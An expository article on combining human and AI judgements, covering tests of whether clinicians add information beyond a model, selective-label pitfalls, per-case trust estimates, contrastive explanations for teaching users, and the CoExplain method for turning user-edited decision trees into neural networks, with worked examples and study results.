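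For example, suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 patients, half of whom are ill. Its best prediction is a 50% risk for each, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor judges 40 of the 50 ill patients and 20 of the 50 others to be ill. The covariance between her judgements and actual illness is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, so using her judgements reduces the error by at least 0.04, to 0.21 or below.

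The researchers looked for such groups in 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally good. But all eight models answered "collapsed" for 148 of the X-rays, and the radiologists could pick out some of the patients for whom this was wrong.

How much this helps is less clear. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, for a net gain of one correct answer over the models. Her judgements were informative, but whether they should replace the models' answer depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to treat a healthy one.

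The study also treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so it may partly have measured agreement among radiologists. The three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage didn't come from having met the patient. A better model might find the same signs in the image.

### What the test cannot show

The test requires the outcomes of both patients in a pair, but past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a person who knows nothing look like an expert.

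Suppose the clinic scans patients only when the clinician suspects pneumonia or the software flags it, and records everyone else as "no pneumonia". Consider 40 pairs of patients who breathe slowly, so the software never flags them. In each pair, the clinician suspects one patient and sends the other home. If she is guessing and 30% of each group has pneumonia, the 40 scans find 12 cases. The records then contain 12 pairs in which she appears to be right about both patients, and no pair can count against her because nobody scans the patients she dismisses. A score of 12 out of 12 would occur by luck alone once in 4,096 attempts, so the test would wrongly credit her with special knowledge.

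This problem affected the bleeding study less because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back within 30 days. The walk-in clinic could phone the patients it sent home, or scan a random sample of them.

Decisions can also change outcomes. If antibiotics clear an infection before the scan, a correct diagnosis looks like a false alarm. Neither paper deals with this. A negative result is also weak evidence, because there may be few informative pairs and the original test works poorly when cases differ in many ways.

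A positive result doesn't identify the missing knowledge. Alur and colleagues mention that emergency doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out, but the test can't confirm that this information was what helped them.

Finally, the test only checks whether the clinician's judgements add anything to the software's answers, and the clinic also needs to know the reverse. To find out, it could pair patients about whom she made the same judgement and swap the software's answers, provided that she recorded her judgement before seeing them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a framework for measuring both, by calculating the value of the information in each side's decisions that the other side doesn't use.

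### Estimating who is right about one case

A test on hundreds of past patients doesn't show a clinician what to do about the current one. The simplest guide is the model's confidence, and many systems encourage users to trust the model when its confidence is above some threshold and to trust themselves otherwise. But a person with a 50% chance of being right should still follow a model with a 60% chance, even if 60% is below the threshold.

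Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimate both chances. Their participants judged from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

1. The person judges 20 cases without help.
2. The system fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules.
3. The person edits the rules until they match how he or she thinks.
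4. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar past cases with known outcomes, applies the person's rules to them, and counts how often the rules are right.

Similar cases count for more in the estimate:

chance that the person is right = average over the ten cases of [ w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5 ], where w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here c is 1 if the person's rules give the right answer for the past case and 0 if not, and d is the distance between that case and the new one. Suppose the rules are right for eight of the ten past cases. If all ten are identical to the new case, d is 0 and the estimate is 80%. If all ten are at a distance of 2, w is one half and the estimate falls to 65%. The system then compares this estimate with the model's confidence.

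In a small preliminary study, Ma and colleagues found no statistical relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy, so asking people how sure they are, though easier, may not identify who is right. The study is too small to settle the matter, but its result is consistent with the question-answering experiment described earlier, in which extra background made people more confident in their mistakes. Someone who consistently applies a bad rule may feel no doubt, but checking the rule against known outcomes would show that it is bad.

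In a trial with 30 people, the researchers tested their method on cases where either the person or the model was right, but not both. It picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a threshold on the model's confidence. That is a useful improvement, but the method still picked wrongly in almost a quarter of these cases.

The main experiment, with 289 valid participants, tested three ways of using the estimates. The first group saw both figures, and their final accuracy was 75.8%. The second group had to answer before seeing the model's recommendation whenever the estimates showed they were more likely to be right than the model, and they scored 76.7%. The third group didn't see the recommendation at all in those cases, and they scored 75.4%. People without help scored 72.1%, people who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence scored 72.0%, and the model alone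 scored 70%. Only the second group's improvement over the confidence group was statistically significant. A quarter of the people who saw both figures said they ignored them.

The method works best for differences in skill and worst for private information. In this task, the person and the model saw the same five facts, so the estimates reflected how well each used them. If a clinician notices that a patient's lips are blue but nobody records it, the estimate will be the same as if the lips were normal. If a case resembles nothing in the records, w shrinks and the estimate moves towards 50%, however much the person knows about such cases.

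### When to change the model

The case for changing the model is strongest when the person's judgements already reflect everything useful in the model's, as well as knowledge the model lacks. Changing the model then helps even the patients who see a colleague without that knowledge.

What to change depends on where the clinician's extra knowledge comes from, and the clinic can investigate this by matching its pairs of patients more strictly. At first it matched them only on breathing rate. If her advantage disappears when the clinic also matches on temperature, the useful fact was in the records but the software wasn't using it, so a new rule should fix the problem. If her advantage remains after matching on everything in the records, no rule based on those records can reproduce it. The clinic would then have to start recording something new or leave that part of the judgement to her. For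 the bleeding score, Alur and colleagues conclude that even a far more complicated algorithm trained on the same nine facts couldn't fully capture what the doctors used.

The knowledge also has to be valid for the patients the change will affect. The clinician's fever rule works for young adults, so she might pass the test on a sample of mostly students and then do harm by applying the rule to everyone. Testing each age group separately would reveal this, if the clinic has enough patients. A confident user with a wrong rule can make a good model worse, so corrections need their own checks.

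### When to teach the person

If the model's answers add information to the person's, but the person's add none to the model's, changing the model to agree with the person would lose knowledge. The person could follow the model, but then nobody would be able to catch its mistakes or manage without it. The alternative is to teach the person what the model has learned.

Ordinary explanations list the reasons for the model's answer without addressing why the person would have answered differently. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that start from the person's likely mistake. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A second model, trained on the choices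 of other laypeople, predicted that many would choose resistance training. The explanation acknowledged that this might build more muscle, but said that pilates would do more for flexibility.

Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with help and then five more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in the last five, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 questions | Later score without help |
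|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| AI suggestion with an ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Comparison with a randomly chosen alternative | 0.41 |
| Comparison with the person's own answer, shown afterwards | 0.43 |
| Comparison with the predicted mistake | 0.47 |

The predicted mistake worked significantly better than the ordinary explanation, which wasn't significantly better than no help. A prediction of what most people would choose did at least as well as the person's actual answer. People also felt more competent and more in control with the prediction than when they had to choose before the AI criticised their choice.

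The new explanations improved what people learned, but not their decisions while using the system. Accuracy with AI help was 0.56 with the new explanations and 0.58 with ordinary ones, and people followed wrong suggestions just as often, 58% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The comparison may have made the wrong suggestion more convincing, because the alternative shown beside it was always worse.

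The study was short and used crowdworkers. Its right answers came from a model of one exercise specialist's judgements, so people learned to agree with that specialist and would also have learned any mistakes the specialist made.

A system can give wrong reasons for right answers. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to sort buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's answers were right in the cases studied, but one group received explanations that described features of the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone sorted more buildings without help and described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions.

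| Help | Buildings sorted correctly afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong explanation | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations gave worse descriptions than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse ones than people who had had no help or people who had seen correct explanations. They also sorted fewer buildings correctly than people who had seen correct explanations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085). The paper's abstract overstates these results.

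Still, the pattern is worrying for a system that accepts corrections. People given wrong explanations sorted buildings better than people who had no help, probably because they had seen many correct answers, but they were no better at saying what distinguished the styles. If we measured only accuracy, the teaching would seem to have worked. But these people might well write down the wrong reasons if asked to write rules for the model.

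Teaching can also work without verbal explanations. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by showing them positions and the program's moves, and relied on the players to work out the principle. They first checked that another AI program that didn't know an idea could learn it from examples and use it. This check takes little effort and helps avoid wasting experts' time on ideas that nobody could learn. The four players improved, but they were among the best in the world, and chess makes it unusually easy to check whether a surprising move is good. A clinic that wanted to teach its staff from the software's successes would need examples with confirmed diagnoses, and its staff might need more guidance than a grandmaster does.

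### When to keep the difference

Sometimes the test shows that the clinician and the software each have useful information that the other lacks. Making either more like the other could then remove the disagreements that reveal mistakes.

Hemmer and colleagues split the possible benefit of combining human and AI judgements into two parts. The inherent part comes from using whichever of the two answers is more accurate in each case, and the collaborative part comes from reaching a joint answer that is better than either. In their experiments, the inherent part grew when people had information that the model lacked, and also when people and the model had different abilities.

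How much a person and a model can gain from combining their answers depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a clinician and a model are each right about 80 patients out of 100. If both are wrong about only four patients, at least one of them is right about the other 96, so choosing well between their answers could add up to 16 correct answers over either alone. If both are wrong about 16 patients, it could add at most four.

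Copying the clinician's rules into the model pushes the pair towards the second situation, as it would have with the four patients described earlier. Shared sources have the same effect, even without correction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and AI may make correlated judgements because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and AI errors must be related for combining their judgements to help, and finds that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect. Useful differences seem hard to create, which is a reason to keep those that already exist.

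The first of two good arguments against keeping a difference between people and the model is that people often fail to use it. In the income experiment, when the model was right, unaided people were right about 80% of the time, which implies that at least one of the two was right in roughly 86% of cases. The best version of the system was right in 76.7%. A difference that nobody can use only confuses people, and the forecasting experiments described earlier showed how easily people waste private information by averaging.

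The other argument is that the model may become so good that the person's contribution does harm. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, pairing a person with an AI works best only when the AI is accurate enough for its help to outweigh the harm people do by misusing it, but not so accurate that it would do better alone. That range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. As models improve, the case for keeping a person's separate judgement will rest increasingly on information that the model can't get.

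Where the difference is worth keeping, it helps to decide in advance when each side's judgement counts. Alur and colleagues, who ran the X-ray study, also propose a general method for this, which fits a separate formula for each group of cases that the models can't tell apart. The formula uses the person's judgement in groups where it helps predict the outcome and gives it no weight in the others. This method doesn't require changing the model or making the person guess when to speak up.

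### A short decision procedure

A team that has noticed a recurring disagreement between its users and its model could proceed as follows.

1. Confirm that both sides want the same outcome and mean the same thing by their terms and measurements. If not, settle that before testing anyone's knowledge.
2. Collect cases in which users recorded their judgement before seeing the model's. Find out what happened in all of them, or in a random sample, including those where nobody took action.
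3. Pair cases that look the same to the model, and check whether the users' judgements still follow the outcome. Then pair cases that users judged the same way, and do the same for the model's answers.
4. If only the users add something, change the model, limiting the change to the kinds of case where their advantage appeared. If only the model does, teach the users, after checking that its explanations are right as well as its answers. If both do, keep them separate and decide which cases depend on whose judgement.
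5. If neither adds anything, change neither. Look for new evidence that would help both, or collect more cases if there were too few to tell.
6. While this is going on, let users override the model in individual cases, but don't turn those overrides into rules. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the users or the mix of cases changes.

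## Turning a user's edited rule into a changed model

Suppose a clinic has followed those steps and concluded that its model should change. A clinician can state the rule she wants in one sentence, such as "patients aged 60 or over are at high risk of heart disease", but a neural network has no obvious place to insert it. The network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant (the bias) and apply a fixed function to the total. No single weight holds what the network has learned about age, and changing one weight usually affects other things too.

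CoExplain, the system Chen and colleagues built for *Editable XAI*, gets around this by using a decision tree, a set of if-then questions that ends in an answer. It first describes the network as a tree, which the user can read and edit, then builds a new network from the edited tree. If the user wants help, it trains that network on data and suggests further edits.

### A tree that imitates the network

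Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. CoExplain trains a decision tree on the network's predictions for a set of cases instead of on the true outcomes. The tree-building algorithm finds the question that best separates the "high" predictions from the "low" ones, such as whether cholesterol is at least 240, then repeats this within each branch. Chen and colleagues tried several tree depths and kept the one that matched the network best.

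The tree therefore reproduces the network's mistakes, as it should, because users can only fix mistakes they can see. The test of a distilled tree is its *explanation fidelity*, which is how often the tree gives the same answer as the model it explains. In CoExplain's user study, fidelity averaged 97.5% for predicting incomes, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease, so the tree and the network gave different answers in about one heart disease case in 29.

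An average like that can hide mismatches that fall mostly on one kind of patient. A user who edits the rule for those patients would then be editing something the network doesn't do. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between fidelity and how well users' edits turned out, but fidelity was high throughout their study, so this is weak evidence about trees that match the network poorly.

### From the edited tree to a new network

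Suppose the user edits the tree until it reads: if age is at least 60, high risk; otherwise, if cholesterol is at least 240, high risk; otherwise, low risk. Each of the two questions gets a pair of neurons in the first layer, one for "yes" and one for "no":

n₁ = σ(age − 60)

n₂ = σ(60 − age)

n₃ = σ(cholesterol − 240)

n₄ = σ(240 − cholesterol)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. It is close to 0 when z is well below zero, 0.5 when z is zero, and close to 1 when z is well above zero. The user's thresholds, 60 and 240, become the neurons' biases.

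The second layer has one neuron for each route through the tree:

r₁ = n₁

r₂ = max(0, n₂ + n₃ − 1)

r₃ = max(0, n₂ + n₄ − 1)

The expression max(0, p + q − 1) does the work of "and". If both conditions are fully true, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one or both are false, it gives 0. So r₂ stands for "under 60 and cholesterol at least 240". The route for patients of 60 or over has only one condition, and its value passes through unchanged. (One example in the paper's text describes the neuron for r₂ as if both attributes had to be above their thresholds. The paper's matrix agrees with the formulas here.)

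Two routes end in "high". The output layer joins them with "or", which is a sum capped at 1:

high = min(1, r₁ + r₂)

low = min(1, r₃)

The network's answer is the larger of the two. The table gives worked examples for a patient aged 50 with cholesterol of 250 and for one close to both thresholds.

| Neuron | Meaning | Aged 50, cholesterol 250 | Aged 59½, cholesterol 239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 60 or over | 0.00 | 0.38 |
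| n₂ | under 60 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| n₃ | cholesterol at least 240 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| n₄ | cholesterol under 240 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| r₁ | 60 or over | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| r₂ | under 60, cholesterol at least 240 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| r₃ | under 60, cholesterol under 240 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| high | | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| low | | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The network and the tree both classify the 50-year-old as high risk. The tree classifies the other patient as low risk, while the network narrowly classifies that patient as high risk.

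Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, which would be true if the first-layer neurons gave only 0 or 1, as a tree's questions do. But training needs a function that changes gradually, so they use the sigmoid, which makes a condition partly true near a threshold. The "low" route is affected most here because it needs two conditions, and their shortfalls add up. On a route with four conditions, each 0.75 true, the result is 0.

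Another way to make "and" gradual is to multiply the four values, which would give 0.32 here. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) recommends a variant based on multiplication for putting rules into networks. The sum, which comes from the logician Łukasiewicz, has the advantage that ordinary neurons can compute it. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) gives the general recipe for joining p conditions, which is to give each a weight of 1 and set the bias to 1 − p.

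### How steep to make the thresholds

Steeper sigmoids bring the network's outputs closer to the tree's. If we multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 20, the patient aged 59½ gets almost 0 for "high" and almost 1 for "low", matching the tree. But a patient with normal cholesterol on their 60th birthday is exactly at the threshold, where n₁ and n₂ are both 0.5 however steep the sigmoid is, so "high" and "low" tie.

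The units of the inputs also matter. The paper's formulas use weights of 1, which works tolerably when age is in years, but software often rescales inputs to run from 0 to 1. If it divides age by 100 and cholesterol by 500 while the weights stay at 1, a 20-year-old with cholesterol of 150 gets 0.46 for "high" and 0.14 for "low", although the user's rule classifies this patient as low risk.

Wang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *TreePIN²*, tested how much this matters with the same construction. (Chen also led the CoExplain paper.) When they made the sigmoids gentler, the newly built networks agreed with their trees on only 54% to 88% of cases across six classification tasks. With a fixed slope of 20, the match was much closer on the two tasks for which they report it. On one of these, spam detection, the tree scored 89.6 out of 100, the new network with the fixed slope 88.6, and the gentler version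 63.8.

They preferred gentle slopes because a steep sigmoid is almost flat except at its threshold, so it provides little gradient for training. In recognising handwritten digits, the gentler network scored much lower than the steep one before training but reached 97.2 afterwards, compared with 94.5 for the steep one. On spam detection, the two scored the same after training.

Early disagreement with the tree did little harm when the goal was to give a network a good start. It matters more when a user has just written the tree and expects the system to follow it. A team building such a system should measure how often the new network matches the user's tree before anyone relies on it.

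Less visibly, the conversion also discards anything the old network had learned that the tree left out, because every weight in the new network comes from the edited tree. A user who changes one threshold therefore also loses the old network's answers wherever the tree's answers differed, unless later training restores them.

### Letting the AI adjust the rule

Before designing CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students write rules by hand. The students often wanted help choosing cut-offs. They also wanted ideas for improving particular branches without losing the rest of their rule. CoExplain has a separate kind of enhancement for each need.

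*Threshold enhancement* keeps the tree's structure and trains only the first layer's biases. For example, the rule gives "low" for a patient aged 58 with cholesterol of 200, with n₁ at only 0.12, but the patient turned out to have heart disease. Training on this case raises the output for "high", mainly by lowering the age threshold. One patient lowers it very slightly and other patients raise it, but it might settle at 57 if most people in their late fifties turned out to be ill. A user with a good reason for choosing 60 can lock the age threshold. CoExplain then freezes the biases of both age neurons, and training can move only the cholesterol threshold.

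*Topology enhancement* lets training adjust all the network's weights, so the tree's structure can also change. The AI can add, drop or reorder questions, or bring in another attribute, such as blood pressure. CoExplain makes room for new questions by adding spare neurons whose weights and biases start at zero, so they have no effect at first.

KBANN, a system from 1994, turned a set of rules into a neural network and refined the network through training. According to *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, KBANN could change the conditions of existing rules but couldn't learn new ones, because it added no neurons during training.

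Spare neurons may not be enough, though. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change would reduce the error. In the later layers, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero outputs zero and influences nothing, so a small change to any one of its weights doesn't affect the error, and the weights stay at zero. Wang and colleagues note that inactive neurons in their networks can get stuck this way. KBANN gave its extra connections small nonzero weights, which would probably help here too.

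Locks are also weaker when the AI can change the structure. Chen and colleagues considered freezing the rules that a user wants to keep, but thought this might reduce accuracy too much. Instead, CoExplain penalises changes to those rules more heavily than other changes. A locked threshold can't move during threshold enhancement, but a protected rule can still change during topology enhancement if the change improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. This matters to a user whose rule comes from a law or a drug label.

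After either kind of enhancement, CoExplain distils the trained network into a new tree and shows it beside the user's own, with a list of what the AI inserted, updated and removed. The user can accept all or only some of the changes.

### Weighing the data against the user

During enhancement, training tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which combines three kinds of error:

loss = data error + λ_b × behaviour error + λ_t × structure error

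The data error measures how far the network's answers are from the true outcomes. The behaviour error measures how far the new answers are from those of the user's tree, and the structure error measures how different the new tree looks. Two sliders, Prediction Similarity and Structure Similarity, set λ_b and λ_t.

A simple case shows what the prediction slider trades off. Suppose 100 patients look identical to the network and 70 of them had heart disease, but the user's rule calls them all low risk. Let p be the network's probability of "high" for these patients. Leaving structure aside and using cross-entropy, the standard error measure for probabilities, the loss per patient is

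−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p) − λ_b log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = 0.7 / (1 + λ_b). If λ_b is 0, p is 0.7 and the data overrule the user. If λ_b is 1, p is 0.35 and the user's answer stands. The switch comes at 0.4.

More generally, the network departs from the user's "low" only when the share of these patients who are ill exceeds (1 + λ_b) / 2. The slider therefore sets how much evidence it takes to overrule the user, and once λ_b reaches 1, no amount is enough. A high setting preserves the user's rule whether it is right or wrong.

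### Counting the edits between two trees

For structure, CoExplain uses the *tree edit distance*. Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, defines it as the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and replacements that turn one tree into another. The example tree has five nodes: two questions and three answers. Suppose the AI shortens it to "age at least 60: high; otherwise low". That takes two edits, deleting the cholesterol question and the "high" answer below it. Two is the minimum because the new tree has two fewer nodes.

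Now suppose the AI's tree has the same questions in the opposite order: "If cholesterol is at least 240, high; otherwise, if age is at least 60, high; otherwise, low." This also takes two edits, one replacement for each question, but it changes no patient's answer. The shorter tree changes the answer for everyone under 60 with high cholesterol, including the 50-year-old in the table. Lowering the age threshold from 60 to 40 counts as a single edit but might change even more answers.

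Users who set only the Structure Similarity slider high may get back a tree that looks familiar but makes predictions that differ from the original's in many cases. Setting only the Prediction Similarity slider high may preserve most predictions but change the tree so much that users no longer recognise it.

The edit distance is awkward to use in training because it is a whole number and depends on a tree that a separate algorithm builds from the network's answers. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the distance the same, and occasionally makes it jump, say from two to three. Training depends on knowing which direction to change the weights to reduce the distance, and a count that stays flat and then jumps doesn't show this.

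CoExplain therefore trains a proxy, a model that predicts the edit distance from the network's weights. The prediction changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce it step by step. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, had used the same idea to keep networks simple enough for a small decision tree to imitate. Their proxy predicted the average number of questions needed to reach a decision in the distilled tree. They trained it on 50 to 100 sets of weights, after building the tree for each set and counting the questions. They generated some of these sets at random and regularly dropped old ones, because a proxy trained on early weights becomes unreliable as the weights change.

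CoExplain's published loss has two problems that matter to anyone reimplementing it. Its structure term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual distance between the trees. Reducing that makes the proxy more accurate but doesn't bring the trees closer together. For that, the loss has to include the predicted distance itself, as the method of Wu and colleagues does with its prediction. The behaviour term compares the answers of two trees, neither of which responds smoothly to the network's weights. The version in the caption of the paper's overview diagram would work, because it compares the network's own answers with those of the user's tree, as the calculation with 100 patients does.

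### Earlier ways to edit a model

Researchers have long converted decision trees into neural networks. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes entropy nets, which start out equivalent to a tree and are then trained in every layer except the first. CoExplain's threshold enhancement trains only the first layer. One of the methods that CoExplain builds on, from *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* (2017), uses a tree only to guide the network's size and starting weights, not to reproduce the tree. These earlier methods were for people training networks. Tools that let users edit a model's reasoning mostly avoided rebuilding the model.

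*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to apply a user's edited rule by changing the model's input, without changing the model. For example, a lender lowers the minimum age in one of its loan approval rules from 30 to 26, but its model learned from decisions made under the old policy. The user edits the age in the rule that explains the model's answer. When a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions applies, the system changes the applicant's age to just over 30 and runs the model again. If the model still rejects the application, a "soft" version of the method keeps the rejection, since something other than age may be the reason. A "hard" version applies the user's rule regardless.

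The change takes effect at once and needs no retraining, but the model never learns the new policy. The researchers tested the method only with simulated users, whose corrections came from rules learned from the full data. The soft version did better in most comparisons when the model was reasonably trained, but the hard version did better when the model was trained on just 2% of the data, because that model had learned too little for its predictions to be useful.

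GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, designed with physicians, works on a kind of model that people can read directly. A generalised additive model gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

The user selects part of a curve and drags, flattens or smooths it. In one case, a physician examined a model trained on data from a hospital with 26,564 child patients. The model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis. Its curve for temperature had a peak at about 96 °F that made no physiological sense, so the physician removed the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician feared that the dip would make sick children look healthier than they were, and flattened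 it.

Here the explanation is the model, so fidelity isn't a concern and an edit does exactly what the curve shows. That is a strong argument for using this kind of model if a clinic can choose, and Chen and colleagues agree that users can edit such models directly. Editing indirectly through a tree, as CoExplain does, makes more sense when the clinic already has a neural network, or when users think in rules and want the AI to help improve those rules.

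### Few attributes and short trees

Each of CoExplain's tasks used four or five attributes, and Chen and colleagues kept the trees to four levels of questions and 16 final answers so that participants could follow them. A full tree of that size has 15 questions, which means 30 neurons per layer, and the networks had about 150 neurons in total. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions and needs 20,460 neurons. That is still a small network by current standards, but nobody could read or sensibly edit the tree. Predicting the edit distance would also be harder, because with fully connected layers the proxy would have to use almost 38 million weights as input. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting large models into parts that users edit separately, but they didn't test this with users.

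A tree of this kind also asks about one attribute at a time. Many medical scores add attributes together, so that a slightly raised blood pressure matters more in an older patient. A tree can only approximate such a score with a series of questions. Topology enhancement makes this a practical problem, because the freed network can learn to combine attributes in ways that the short tree shown to the user can't express. As the network gets better at this, the tree may reveal less about what the user is accepting.

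The method works on tables of named attributes and cannot directly handle images, sound or text. The study's tasks all had two possible answers. The conversion can handle more than two, but predicting a quantity, such as a price in dollars, would need a different conversion.

Chen and colleagues tried this on heart tracings, using other software to extract measurements such as the length of each phase of the heartbeat. They took rules from a textbook, divided them into nine linked trees, and trained networks to make 21 diagnoses. The 92% accuracy is probably less impressive than it sounds, because most patients have few of the 21 conditions and answering "no" is usually right. The rules came from a textbook rather than from users, so the demonstration doesn't show whether cardiologists could edit such rules well. Editing the rules also couldn't correct a wrong measurement. If the software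 misjudges where a heartbeat begins, every rule that uses the heartbeat's length will use a wrong number.

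## An experiment with a deliberate knowledge gap and editable rules

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain, their system for editing a neural network through a decision tree, with 43 university students. They wanted the students and the AI to disagree for a known reason, so they created a controlled mismatch by basing each side's knowledge on different past cases. In the card game described earlier, the mismatch came from which cards people saw.

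### Two populations from one dataset

In the study's three tasks, the AI predicted whether a person's income, the price of a house or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. For each task, the researchers split a public dataset in two, dividing the income and heart disease records by sex and the houses by whether they were more or less than 50 years old.

The researchers trained a network on one part, the *guideline population*, distilled the network into a decision tree, and gave participants the tree as a "guideline rule" to serve as their background knowledge. They trained the AI on the other part, the *training population*. They liken the guideline to partial textbook knowledge that people can't apply directly in practice, like the fever rule the walk-in clinician learned from a book about young adults.

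The split by sex limited what editing the rules could fix, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The AI used four facts about heart patients (age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate) and five about earners (age, education, marital status, investment gains and weekly hours), but neither set included sex. A man and a woman with the same four values for the heart prediction therefore got the same result, even if one was much more likely to be ill. No edit could give men and women different rules, so improving the AI for one sex could easily make it worse for the other. The house-price AI did use the age of the house, so an editor could in principle have written separate rules for old and new houses.

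### How large the gap was

Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the populations in two ways. One, the *Wasserstein distance*, compares the facts about the cases, such as age. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves (SciPy documentation, *wasserstein_distance*).

Suppose half the patients in one population are 50 and half are 60, while in the other a quarter are 50 and three quarters are 60. Moving a quarter of the first population from 50 to 60 makes the two match, so the distance is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years. Years and cholesterol readings aren't comparable, so analysts often rescale each attribute first, for instance by dividing by its standard deviation. The study gives one unitless figure per task, probably an average over rescaled attributes.

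The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares how common each answer is:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers y of P(y) × ln[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

Suppose 25% of patients are at high risk in population P and 60% in population Q. Then

KL = 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.60) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.40) ≈ −0.22 + 0.47 = 0.25

The result is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they differ more. It depends slightly on the order of P and Q, and swapping them gives 0.27.

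| Task | Split by | Wasserstein distance (facts) | KL divergence (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| House price | Age of house | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Heart disease | Sex | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Old and new houses differed a lot in their attributes, partly because age was one of them, but similar shares of each were expensive. The groups of heart patients had more similar readings, but their shares at high risk differed at least as much as in the example.

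A rule carries over only if the same facts lead to the same answer in both populations, and neither figure measures that. Two populations could match exactly on both measures and still need opposite rules. The AI's accuracy is a more direct sign of the gap. It averaged 78.9% in the training population and 49.5% in the guideline population, a fall of 29 points. The models Liu and colleagues tested on unfamiliar defendants and biographies lost only 7 to 14 points.

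### What the participants did

Fifteen students could read the AI's decision tree but not change it. Fourteen wrote and edited a tree by hand, and another 14 did so with CoExplain's AI suggestions. Everyone did all three tasks in random order, which took about an hour.

For each task, participants learned what the attributes meant, studied the guideline rule and then worked through 20 cases. In each case, the editors could first revise their tree. Everyone then predicted the AI's answer, once without its tree on screen and once with it. Finally, they saw the AI's answer and the true one. The instructions stressed that participants should estimate the AI's prediction, not give their own.

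The editors wrote their own rule, starting from the guideline rather than the tree that the AI had learned, and CoExplain built a new network from that rule. Manual editing therefore replaced the trained AI, though in the third group the AI's suggestions could restore some of what it had learned.

### Predicting the AI's answers

*Simulation accuracy* is how often a person correctly predicts what the model will answer. The table gives the averages without the tree on screen, then with it.

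| Task | Readers | Manual editors | AI-assisted editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Both groups of editors did significantly better than the readers, and the manual and AI-assisted editors did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' advantage to the generation effect, in which people learn material better when they produce it than when they only read it.

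Readers scored surprisingly low with the tree on screen. The trees matched the AI on about 97% of cases, so anyone who traced each case through the tree should have scored close to that. On house prices, seeing the tree made almost no difference to their scores. Some readers may have answered according to what made sense to them. One complained that the tree gave a low price for more bedrooms "when logically it should be high".

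Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found something similar when 200 people predicted a simulated AI's answers from graphs with highlighted regions. Even when the highlights were entirely correct, only some participants did much better than chance. Showing people an accurate explanation doesn't ensure that they use it. CoExplain's editors may have done better partly because building a tree is good practice in reading one.

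### Distance from the guideline, time and suggestions

The researchers also counted how many edits separated each final tree from the guideline rule. The average was 13.74 for the AI that readers saw, 3.13 for manual editors and 6.64 for AI-assisted editors.

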